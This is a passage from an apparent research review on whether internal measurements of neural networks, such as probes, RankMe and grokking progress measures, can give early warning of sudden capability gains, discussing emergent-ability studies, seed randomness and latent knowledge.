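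This can be reconciled with Huang and colleagues' finding that causal features are the most reliable predictors, because the two studies compared different things. Huang and colleagues compared answers from a single model, and an answer is likely to be wrong when something it depends on goes wrong. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues compared many networks, and a feature can distinguish networks that learned different rules even if it is only a by-product. The attention experiments also raise a problem for tests of causal use, since a component that looks unimportant in familiar conditions may matter a great deal in new ones. Forcing uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

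Predicting a rule this way is closer to what a forecaster needs, because it requires neither the unfamiliar inputs nor the model's answers to them. But the evidence comes from hundreds of tiny networks trained on the same ambiguous data, and the researchers knew both candidate rules in advance. A forecaster studying large language models usually has a few models at most and no list of the rules they might have learned.

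## Why capability gains can look sudden

A leading indicator matters most when an ability seems to arrive without warning. A gain is abrupt when performance rises from about chance to well above it over a small part of the range a researcher examines. That range can be the sizes of finished models or the steps in one training run.

A sudden rise in a score can come from a scoring threshold, a long task in which small errors compound, a change in how the network solves the task, or chance. A better world model would explain only some of these jumps, and an internal measurement would not always give more warning than a well-chosen test of behavior. Better prompting can also raise a score suddenly, but in that case the trained network already had the ability.

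### Scores with a threshold

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) began the debate about sudden gains in language models. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and it collects dozens of examples. On a test of short arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, the amount used to train the model with 13 billion weights.

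Wei and colleagues argue that nobody could have predicted these sudden gains by extrapolating from smaller models. They describe a case where people drew the wrong lesson from a lack of improvement. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance on a test of word meaning called Word in Context. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason, and proposed trying a different design at a similar size. Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, later beat chance with 540 billion weights.

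In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the choice of score. Suppose a test gives credit for a five-digit answer only if every digit is right, and errors in different digits are independent. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%. Both steps add 20 points to per-digit accuracy, but the first raises the score by about 14 points and the second by about 42. Quanta Magazine reported that when Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for individual digits, the improvement looked gradual.

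Wei and colleagues had already considered whether all-or-nothing scoring explains the jumps. On six of their tasks, the probability a model gave to the right answer improved even at sizes where its test score stayed near chance. But they thought the scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice and other classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right.

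Multiple-choice accuracy has a threshold too, since a question counts as correct once the right option is slightly more probable than the others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) therefore rescored saved checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. On both measures, performance still rose sharply once the model's error at predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level.

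By 2026, the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and in internal representations. According to the survey, it is still unclear which jumps in behavior reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws a similar distinction and defines any emergent ability relative to the score, the series of models and the data.

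If a scoring threshold causes the jump, a sudden improvement in the world model is the wrong explanation, because the underlying performance improved steadily. Measuring the model's internals might have shown this steady improvement, but the probability of the correct answer would also have shown it and takes much less work to collect. This comparison is based on reasoning, not an experiment, but it suggests that a forecaster should try a continuous score before training probes.

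### Long tasks that multiply small errors

Sometimes only complete success matters. If a software agent deletes the wrong file at step 49 of 50, partial credit for the first 48 steps is not much use to the owner of the file. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that the agent cannot recover from a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ:

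| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

On a 50-step task, raising an agent's per-step reliability from 0.90 to 0.99 takes it from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding. The probabilities multiply as they do in the five-digit example, but here the jump is a real gain for anyone who needs the whole task done.

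This formula only converts improvement on individual steps into improvement on final answers. Wei and colleagues point out that a jump in final answers doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rises above chance. The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, which can be false. The taxi network, for example, tended to lose track of its position well into long rides, so a forecast based on its reliability on short rides would have been too optimistic about long ones.

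A better world model could cause this kind of jump in two ways, though no study described here has tested this reasoning on language models. It could make each step more reliable, for example by helping the agent keep track of which files it has changed. It could also help the agent notice mistakes, since noticing that a step has failed requires some expectation of what should have happened. If an agent that gets 90% of steps right starts repairing 90% of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 99% per step. Its success rate on 50-step tasks would rise from 0.5% to 61%, even if it made mistakes just as often.

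A forecaster can often foresee this kind of jump from behavior alone, by measuring reliability on short tasks and calculating the success rate on longer ones, but the forecast can be imprecise. If an agent succeeds in 990 of 1,000 trial steps, its true per-step reliability could plausibly be between about 0.984 and 0.996, which implies a success rate between 45% and 82% on 50-step tasks. An internal measurement would help if it showed that reliability was about to change, or that it would fall as tasks got longer.

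Measures of world-model quality can also make gradual improvement look sudden. In the compression test, a pair of histories fails if there is a mismatch on even one of 30 continuations. If a network has an independent 90% chance of treating each continuation correctly, it passes about 4% of pairs. At 99%, it passes 74%. A researcher who plotted this score over training might conclude that a coherent world model had suddenly formed, when the network had only gradually become more consistent.

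### A network that changes its method

A network can also improve by replacing one way of solving a problem with another. The clearest example is grokking, where a network learns its training examples early but begins to handle new ones only after much more training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a small transformer as it groks modular addition.

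Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 is 7 past a full turn. In one experiment, a network received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to predict the result. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to almost 100%.

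The finished network does the sum by rotation:

1. It converts each number into a position on a circle, which it stores as a sine and a cosine. The number a goes to the angle 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number called the frequency. At k = 14, the number 100 goes to about 140° and 20 goes to about 172°.
2. It combines the two positions into the position of their sum, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y. The result here is 312°.
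3. For every possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the difference between this angle and the angle for c. The cosine is 1 only if c is the correct answer. The number 7 goes to 312°, so it gets a 1.
4. It repeats this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results for each candidate.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, while the right answer, 7, scores 1. But 15 scores −0.99 at k = 35. If all five frequencies counted equally, 7 would total 5 and 15 would total about 1.4.

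This is a small world model in which the states are positions on a circle and adding a number is a rotation. The network also uses this model. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made its performance much worse, while removing everything else slightly improved it.

Nanda and colleagues then turned this knowledge into two progress measures, which are quantities that track the growth of a mechanism before the behavior changes. Both use the loss, a penalty that is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Restricted loss is the loss after the researchers delete everything from the output except the five frequencies, so it falls as the rotation method becomes able to do the task. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after they delete only those frequencies. It rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers. Computing both at each stage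 of training revealed three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During the middle phase, the network builds the rotation method while its memorized answers still interfere with its output on new pairs. Weight decay, a training rule that constantly pulls all weights toward zero, seems to drive the change. The rotation method needs smaller weights than the memorized answers, so weight decay favors it and eventually removes the memorized part. Accuracy on new pairs jumps only during this removal, after the rotation method is in place.

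In this case a better world model does explain the jump, and an internal measure began improving thousands of epochs earlier. But the researchers could define that measure only because they had studied the finished network and knew which five frequencies it used. They also measured how strongly the weights concentrate on any small set of frequencies, which does not require knowing the five. That second measure rose sharply only during cleanup, when accuracy on new pairs also rose. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

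A progress measure built for one network may also miss the same progress in another. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that different measures work for modular addition and modular multiplication. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work reporting that even networks trained on the same task, modular addition, can learn different mechanisms when the training settings change.

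It is also unclear how much of this applies to language models. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint, and the delay disappeared with enough training data. Barez and colleagues note that pretraining differs from grokking experiments in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes through the data, and that nobody has shown that the numerical results carry over. Researchers have found internal changes that precede abilities in some language models, and the next section examines how reliable these signals are.

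### Chance

A random number called the seed determines a network's initial weights and often the order of its training data. Developers of large models usually can't afford to train the same model many times with different seeds, so they rarely know how much of a result is due to luck.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful networks grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A curve based on one network per size would probably have shown a similar jump. The two groups also appeared when accuracy was replaced with a continuous score, so all-or-nothing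 scoring does not explain them.

Size still mattered, since one-layer networks never solved the longer sums, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A forecaster who trained one network at each size could easily mistake the size at which success became likely for the size at which it became possible.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced one of its final layers and its output layer with random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, some copies scored close to zero and others at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Much of this difference came from whether a copy learned to answer in the multiple-choice format at all, so it is weak evidence of how well the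 copies knew the subjects. With the same mixture, the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently scored around or above 25%.

Chance affects both whether and when a model gains an ability. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied the Pythia language models, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size, and gave each model simple prompts, such as a list of numbers to repeat. They counted an ability as present once the correct next token became the model's top prediction.

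Models of the same size learned to repeat the list at very different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. All those with at least 160 million weights did learn it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. When the ability appeared, the probability of the correct token rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints, which were mostly 1,000 training steps apart.

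To find what had changed, the researchers took the first checkpoint with the ability and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 of its attention heads (the parallel units that make up a transformer's attention) into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint was therefore not attending to the right tokens, but it could already do most of the remaining computation.

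Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and the abilities elementary. Their method can't forecast by itself because it needs the later checkpoint. A better world model is not an obvious explanation, since copying from an earlier list takes hardly any knowledge of a domain. For a task such as Othello, where the state of a square depends on particular earlier moves, a network might need the right attention patterns before it can build a good world model. Luck in finding those patterns would then also affect when the world model develops. This is a guess, and testing it would mean tracking probes and attention patterns over many seeds.

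Where timing is random, a forecast should give the probability that the ability has appeared at each model size or amount of training. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. Many small training runs could provide the first estimates, but someone monitoring a single large run would want an internal measurement that distinguishes lucky runs from unlucky ones before the ability appears. Baherwani and colleagues did not test for such a measurement.

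The amount of luck may depend on how broad the ability is. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by van der Wal and others, which found that abilities generally emerged at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differed substantially. The Pythia results may differ because Baherwani and colleagues tested single prompts, and even prompts for the same task became solvable at different times. A benchmark averages over many prompts, so much of the luck may cancel out. Forecasts of a broad score could then be fairly reliable even if forecasts of the individual skills within it were not, which is a problem if a dangerous ability depends on a single skill.

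## Do internal changes come before behavioral ones during training?

Nanda and colleagues' grokking network began building its rotation method thousands of epochs before its accuracy on new pairs jumped, but they could recognize this only by studying the finished network. Other researchers have since compared saved checkpoints of more networks, including language models, to look for early internal changes. They often found that a probe could read the answer to a task before the model could give it. However, the probes usually succeeded so early, and in so many cases, that their success would have been little help in forecasting what was coming or when.

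### Requirements for a leading indicator

A forecaster would need a leading indicator to meet five requirements:

- It changes before the ability shows in behavior.
- The lead is long enough to act on, and regular enough to suggest a date.
- It concerns the ability in question, rather than training progress in general.
- It rarely changes when the ability is not coming.
- It adds something to the loss curve and other cheap measurements of behavior.

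An internal change can easily come before a behavioral one without helping to predict it. Suppose a forecaster predicts a new ability whenever a training run passes step 1,000. Every ability the network learns after that step will follow the prediction, but the prediction is worthless. The same is true of any event that happens early in every run, so a study that reports only how often an internal change came first has not shown that the change is informative.

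### A collapse in the first thousand steps

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing two numbers, judging whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones, adding, multiplying, and finding the remainder after a division. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and transformer. Billa counted a combination as learned from the first of three consecutive checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy.

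At each checkpoint, Billa measured how many independent directions the activations used for each task. The measure, called RankMe, starts with the final layer's activations on 200 examples, arranged in a table with one row per example. A standard calculation (singular value decomposition) separates the table into independent directions and gives each one a size σᵢ. Then:

RankMe = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

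If the activations spread equally over k directions, RankMe is k. With two directions, it is 2 if they are equal in size and about 1.4 if one is nine times the size of the other. RankMe doesn't depend on what the directions represent, so unlike the four measures of world-model quality, it can be computed without knowing the true state.

In every network and for every task, RankMe dropped sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. On the three tasks Billa calls hard (addition, multiplication and remainders), RankMe reached its lowest point before the network learned the task at the middle level of difficulty. This happened in all 18 combinations of task and network size, and again when Billa repeated the training with other seeds. The larger networks learned the other five tasks during the drop, so RankMe gave no advance signal in those cases.

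The steps at which two of the networks learned some of the tasks show how much the lead varied:

| Task | Network with 405,000 weights | Network with 85 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copy five digits | 700 | 500 |
| Sort five digits | 1,100 | 900 |
| Add two one-digit numbers | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Add two two-digit numbers | 5,700 | 3,500 |
| Multiply a one-digit by a two-digit number | 6,900 | 3,500 |
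| Multiply two two-digit numbers | Never | 43,000 |

The collapse always came within roughly the first 1,000 steps, so it had to come before anything the networks learned later. Billa also sorted the tasks into easy and hard by when the networks learned them, so hard tasks came after the collapse by definition. The perfect record also breaks down in the few cases where the collapse could have come second. In a count that appears to include all three levels of difficulty, RankMe changed first in 89% of hard cases for two of the larger networks, both of which learned to multiply one-digit numbers within 900 steps.

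An earlier internal change also doesn't show when behavior will change. The internal collapse for multiplication happened once, near the start of training, but the 85-million-weight network learned its easiest level at step 500 and its hardest at step 43,000. Billa found that the depth of the collapse predicted the order in which a network would learn the hard tasks no better than chance.

Billa concludes that a forecaster can use RankMe to predict whether a network will learn an ability, but not when. The experiment could hardly test this because the networks learned 142 of the 144 combinations, so a forecaster who always predicted success would have been right almost every time without measuring anything. One of the two exceptions is uninformative because Billa stopped the largest network at step 18,000, before it could be expected to multiply two-digit numbers. In the other, the smallest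 network never learned to do so in 100,000 steps, even though its RankMe for multiplication had collapsed and recovered like the rest. A proper test needs many runs that fail. The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues trained with ten seeds per size would be suitable, because some of the smaller ones never learned to repeat a list while others of the same size did.

Billa's data also show that a simple behavioral measure, the log-probability each network gave to the right answer, moved about as early as RankMe. In no hard case did RankMe reach its lowest point before the log-probability had made a quarter of its eventual improvement. RankMe reached that point before the log-probability was halfway in every hard case for the smallest network, but in only 22% for the 85-million-weight one. Billa reasonably rejects the halfway point as the date of an ability because accuracy was then only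 0% to 15%, but a forecaster can still use the log-probability as a warning signal. It may be no more specific than RankMe, since the probability of the right answer rises as soon as a network learns that answers consist of digits. But RankMe needs to give a better warning than the log-probability to justify looking inside the network.

Billa's RankMe result for remainders may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the networks' activations barely distinguished one question from another. RankMe fell to about 2.0 at every network size, and Billa takes this as the number of dimensions the task needs, since a circle has two. But the network that Nanda and colleagues studied used about ten dimensions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Billa's networks also could not yet do the task when their RankMe was lowest.

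Billa also trained probes to read the right output token from the final layer. At the last checkpoint before a network learned a task, the probes usually did much better than the network. For adding two-digit numbers, for example, the smallest network got 43% of answers right and the probe scored 75%. But Billa scored the network on whole answers and the probe on single digits. If the probe's errors were independent, 75% per digit would give 56% of two-digit answers and 42% of three-digit answers, so this difference in scoring may explain most of the gap. This objection is weaker for remainders, where most answers have one digit and the gap was similar (46% for the network and 79% for the probe).

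### One late ability in Pythia

Billa then measured RankMe in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion weights. On seven sets of test prompts, RankMe collapsed between steps 32 and 256 of 143,000, then partly recovered. It didn't give useful advance notice of behavioral changes on any of the seven sets, which Billa attributes to the prompts being easy for models of this size.

Billa screened seven more benchmarks to find a hard task and chose logical deduction from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tests for language models. This task requires working out the order of several objects from clues. The 2.8-billion-weight model scored 0% until step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. RankMe had collapsed by step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, so Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps.

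That number describes how late the ability came, since the collapse happens at about the same time for every benchmark. Billa chose the task because the ability came late, which guaranteed a long lead. The 410-million-weight model is a more useful case. Its RankMe for the same problems also collapsed at step 32, to a similar low point (6.8 against 7.8), but its accuracy peaked at 28% at step 100,000 and then fell to 4%. A forecaster who treated the collapse as a sign that the ability was coming would have made the same forecast for both models and been wrong about one.

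The study does support a narrower kind of forecast, which uses a small model to predict how RankMe will develop in a larger one. The order of the seven benchmarks by RankMe was nearly the same in the 160-million-weight model as in the model 17.5 times its size, with a rank correlation above 0.92 at 71 of their 72 shared checkpoints. But such a forecast is of little use if RankMe does not predict abilities.

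### Probes that succeed from the start

Probing for a task's content might be more specific than counting directions. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight checkpoints between step 1,000 and step 143,000. The tasks were four families of prompts with known right answers. Some added distracting cues, and some set the right answer against one that training had made more likely.

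For each model, checkpoint and family, Xun measured how well a linear probe could read the target variable from the activations, and how well the model's own scores for the possible answers reflected it. Both measurements use AUC-ROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored at least 0.990 at every model size and every checkpoint, while the models' answers improved slowly:

| Model | Probe, all checkpoints | Answers, step 1,000 | Answers, step 8,000 | Answers, step 32,000 | Answers, step 143,000 |
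|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | At least 0.990 | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.711 |
| 2.8 billion | At least 0.990 | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.791 | 0.968 |
| 6.9 billion | At least 0.990 | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| 12 billion | At least 0.990 | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.752 | 0.909 |

Xun takes this as strong support for using probes as early-warning sensors. The result does show that information can become readable long before a model's answers reflect it. But the probe was already close to perfect at the first checkpoint, so the data do not show when the information became readable, and the probe's score had little room to rise afterward. The probe also did not distinguish the models from one another, scoring the same for the 1-billion-weight model, whose answers ended at 0.711, as for the 2.8-billion-weight model, whose answers ended at 0.968.

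Xun also tested whether the model used the direction that the probe read. At each checkpoint, Xun added a vector along that direction to the activations and compared the effect on the answer with the effect of random vectors of the same length. The two effects were statistically indistinguishable in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, the edit pushed the model away from the right answer. In the fifth, the 12-billion-weight model at step 8,000, the edit helped, but that effect had disappeared by step 16,000. Since about two of 48 comparisons would cross Xun's threshold by chance, this one success is weak evidence that the model used the direction.

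If causal use had developed gradually, it might have been a better indicator than decodability. Xun found no gradual development, but the edit may have been too weak to detect it. The edit vector had the same length at every model size and checkpoint, while activity along the probe's direction grew by up to 57 times during training. Xun replies that stronger edits within the range tested had no more effect. Even so, the largest effect anywhere was smaller than the typical random variation in the two largest models.

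Xun fixed the hypotheses and the rules for judging them before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present a chance pattern as a finding. The hypotheses were that control over the model's answers begins at a definite point that shifts with model size, and that it develops in a consistent direction over training. Both tests were inconclusive. The estimated effect of size was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.87, and the trend over training was clear in only three of the six models. Progress reversed in about a third of the cases. Xun's explanation is that readability, answers and steering develop at different speeds, so no single starting point describes all three.

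When a probe succeeds extremely early in training, it is also unclear how much the network learned at all. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* using OLMo 3, an open family of language models with public checkpoints. They gave the 32-billion-weight model nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations while it processed one of them, and asked it which sentence that was. They also trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers.

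After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is exactly chance. By the end of pretraining, the probe had reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. But the probe already scored 37.2% on the network before any training, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels, so part of what the first probe read was never learned. Even with random weights, the network's architecture carries a trace of a disturbance to one sentence forward to later tokens. A researcher who saw only the trained checkpoints could have mistaken this trace for the first sign of a new ability.

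The apparent size of the gap also depended on the test. Rubin and colleagues chose to disturb the first layer's activations because that gave the finished model its highest score. When they disturbed a later layer just as strongly, the same model was right only 37.7% of the time. A forecaster's measurement of the lead between probe and answer would therefore depend on which version of the test counts as the ability.

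### The output layer's own learning

A gap between probe and answer can arise because the last step of the network is still learning. A language model's output layer holds one row of weights, w, for each token in its vocabulary. The model's score for a token is the product of that row and the final activations, h. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by:

Δscore = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

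The score can therefore rise because the activations improved, the output row improved, or both changed together, and behavioral tests measure only the combined effect.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by running one checkpoint's activations through another checkpoint's output layer. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the 1-billion-weight Pythia model at step 1,000 scored the wrong verb, "is", higher than "are". With the same activations and the final checkpoint's output layer, it scored "are" higher. Across 320 such prompts, the swap raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. The gain depended on how the two layers happened to line up, because accuracy fell to 57% when He and colleagues first rotated the final layer to match the one it replaced as closely as possible.

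They also tracked every row of the output layer across 32 checkpoints. In three Pythia models, the layer reorganized most between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo 2, an earlier model in the OLMo family, the strongest change came between 1% and 3% of the way through the main training phase but did not stand out clearly from random variation.

He and colleagues then compared probes with answers on tasks where the model chooses between a right and a wrong word, so guessing scores 50%. The table covers tasks where the probe started near chance, so a later high score reflects something the network learned.

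| Task and Pythia model | Probe, untrained | Probe, step 512 | Answers, step 512 | Probe, step 2,000 | Answers, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple subject–verb agreement, 6.9 billion weights | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement across a phrase, 6.9 billion | 43% | 95% | 49% | 100% | 90% |
| Agreement across a relative clause, 1 billion | 56% | 100% | 22% | 100% | 55% |
| Reflexive pronouns, 6.9 billion | 60% | 63% | 48% | 85% | 90% |

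On the agreement tasks, the probe improved from near chance before the answers did. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, answers on the first two tasks had already improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint, so the lead lasted only a few hundred steps and can't be measured precisely from the data. For reflexive pronouns ("herself" or "himself"), the probe and the answers improved together. For other tasks, the comparison is weaker evidence of a lead. Even in the untrained model, a probe could tell which of two numbers in the prompt was larger 86% of the time, probably because it learned a value for each number from the number's token.

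A slow output layer does not explain the whole lead, because at step 512 none of the other intermediate output layers did better than chance on simple agreement. The activations distinguished singular from plural subjects, but along a direction that no output layer available at that stage converted into the right verb. The network had to align its activations and output rows before its answers could improve.

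He and colleagues tested whether the output layer's learning affects the timing by training small models of 31 million weights that differed only in how fast that layer learned. They compared a probe for how common the next token would be with the model's own predictions of the same thing. The gap between the two closed by step 1,024 when the layer learned at the normal rate or four times as fast, and by step 2,048 when it learned at a quarter of the normal rate. The final losses were almost identical. The result is only suggestive, because changing the output layer's learning speed also changed the activations and they ran each version only once.

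If this result holds in larger models, a forecaster could not apply a lead time measured under one training recipe to another. Developers might change the output layer's learning rate for unrelated reasons and shift when abilities show in behavior, without changing the finished model much. Forecasts based on small or briefly trained models have the same problem. He and colleagues point out that behavior in such models can understate what the activations contain, while a probe alone would lead a forecaster to expect better answers than the model can yet give. This matters less for abilities that appear halfway through training, because the output layer settles so early.

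### Program states that improved with behavior

Unlike these studies, *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) tracked a representation of a changing world, which is what a forecaster interested in world models would want to measure. It used Karel, a simple teaching language in which a program moves a robot around a grid. The programs use five operations, which move the robot, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up markers. Each operation changes the state of the world, meaning the grid and the robot's place in it, in a fixed way.

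Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million weights on 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations. Each program followed five pairs of grids showing its starting and finishing states. The network never received the states in between. To test it, they gave it five pairs of grids for a new problem and checked whether the program it wrote turned every starting grid into the right finishing grid. By the end of training, it succeeded 92.4% of the time.

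For the first half of training, accuracy stayed at about 10% and the network often wrote the same program whatever the problem. Between 50% and 75% of the way through, its programs became varied and began to resemble the training programs, but accuracy rose only to 25%. Accuracy then climbed to over 90% in the last quarter, while the network's error at predicting training-style programs kept falling at about the same rate as before. Someone who watched only this error would have had no sign that accuracy was about to jump, so an internal measurement had a chance to add information.

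Jin and Rinard recorded the network's activations about every 5% of training as it wrote programs, and ran those programs to get the true state after each operation. They trained probes to read the direction the robot faced, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The probes' scores were lowest in the middle phase and rose through the last quarter along with the share of correct programs. At the end, a linear probe scored 63% and a probe with two hidden layers scored 82%.

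The probes' early scores would have misled a forecaster, because they were sometimes high in the first half of training, when the network could do almost nothing. About 20% of the way through, for example, it answered every problem with nine commands to pick up a marker. The robot never moves in that program, so a probe can learn to predict the state without relying on anything the network has learned.

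To separate what the network represented from what the probe computed, Jin and Rinard changed the meaning of the operations and trained new probes on the same activations. One version swapped the meanings of left and right turns. Another changed the meaning of every operation, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward. The score of a probe with one hidden layer fell from 79.1% to 76.7% with left and right swapped, and to 66.7% when every operation changed. If the activations held only a list of the operations so far, a probe should have learned the new rules as easily as the old ones.

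The difference between a probe's scores under the true and the changed rules is a better measure of what the network had learned. When Jin and Rinard plotted this difference for swapped turns over training, the misleading early scores disappeared, because a probe could predict the trivial programs equally well under either set of rules. The remaining difference was small, at 2.3 points for this probe, but it can be attributed to the network.

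Jin and Rinard describe the internal representation and the ability as emerging "in lockstep". Over the second half of training, the probes' scores explained 82% to 90% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the probe. This is good evidence that the two are connected, but it cannot show which came first. Two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate strongly even if one starts a little earlier, and measurements taken every 5% of training would miss a shorter lead. The method may also link the two, because the researchers probed the activations while the network wrote its own programs, and a network that writes poor programs visits different states from one that writes good ones.

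The probes could also predict, to a small extent, the state after operations the network had not yet written. Two operations ahead, the strongest probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for assuming the state would stay the same. This suggests that the activations contain information about upcoming operations, but a lead of two tokens within one program does not help predict which abilities will appear later in training.

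A measurement that improves together with an ability could still help confirm the ability when it is hard to test directly. In this experiment, direct testing was easy because Jin and Rinard already had to execute the network's programs to label the states for their probes, and the same execution shows whether each program is correct.

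## Knowledge that can be decoded but is not shown in behavior

Probes on the Pythia models could read answers long before the models gave them, and finished models can have a similar gap. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights, on 1,200 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises. The conclusion followed in half of the problems, but the model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with 89.8% accuracy on argument structures left out of the probe's training.

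The probe measures latent knowledge, while the elicitation gap is the difference between the model's score in ordinary use and its score with the best method anyone has tried. The model got 90.2% right when it could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning first, so the elicitation gap on this task is at least 40 points. Capability overhang also includes whatever untried methods would bring out, so it is at least as large as the elicitation gap. An elicitation gap can exist without latent knowledge, since a calculator raises a model's arithmetic score even if no probe could find the sums in its activations.

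To argue from latent knowledge to a capability overhang, and so forecast a jump in ability from a probe, a forecaster has to defend five claims: the probe finds the right answer in the activations; the model, not the probe, computed that answer; the rest of the network could use it; methods that take little effort would make the network use it; and the score will jump once somebody applies them. Each claim can be false even if all the earlier ones are true.

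### The size of the gap

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect wrong answers from a model's activations. The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe on these tokens had an AUC-ROC of 0.85 for Mistral-7b-instruct, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the model's output probabilities.

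They then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. This hardly helped on questions that the model usually got right. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some other groups, including questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined the gap more precisely. They collected many candidate answers to a question and paired each correct one with each incorrect one. A scoring method's knowledge of the fact is then:

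K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

An external scoring method uses only the model's output probabilities, for example by asking the model whether an answer is correct and taking the probability of "True". An internal method can also use the activations, as a probe does. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method has a higher K than every external one.

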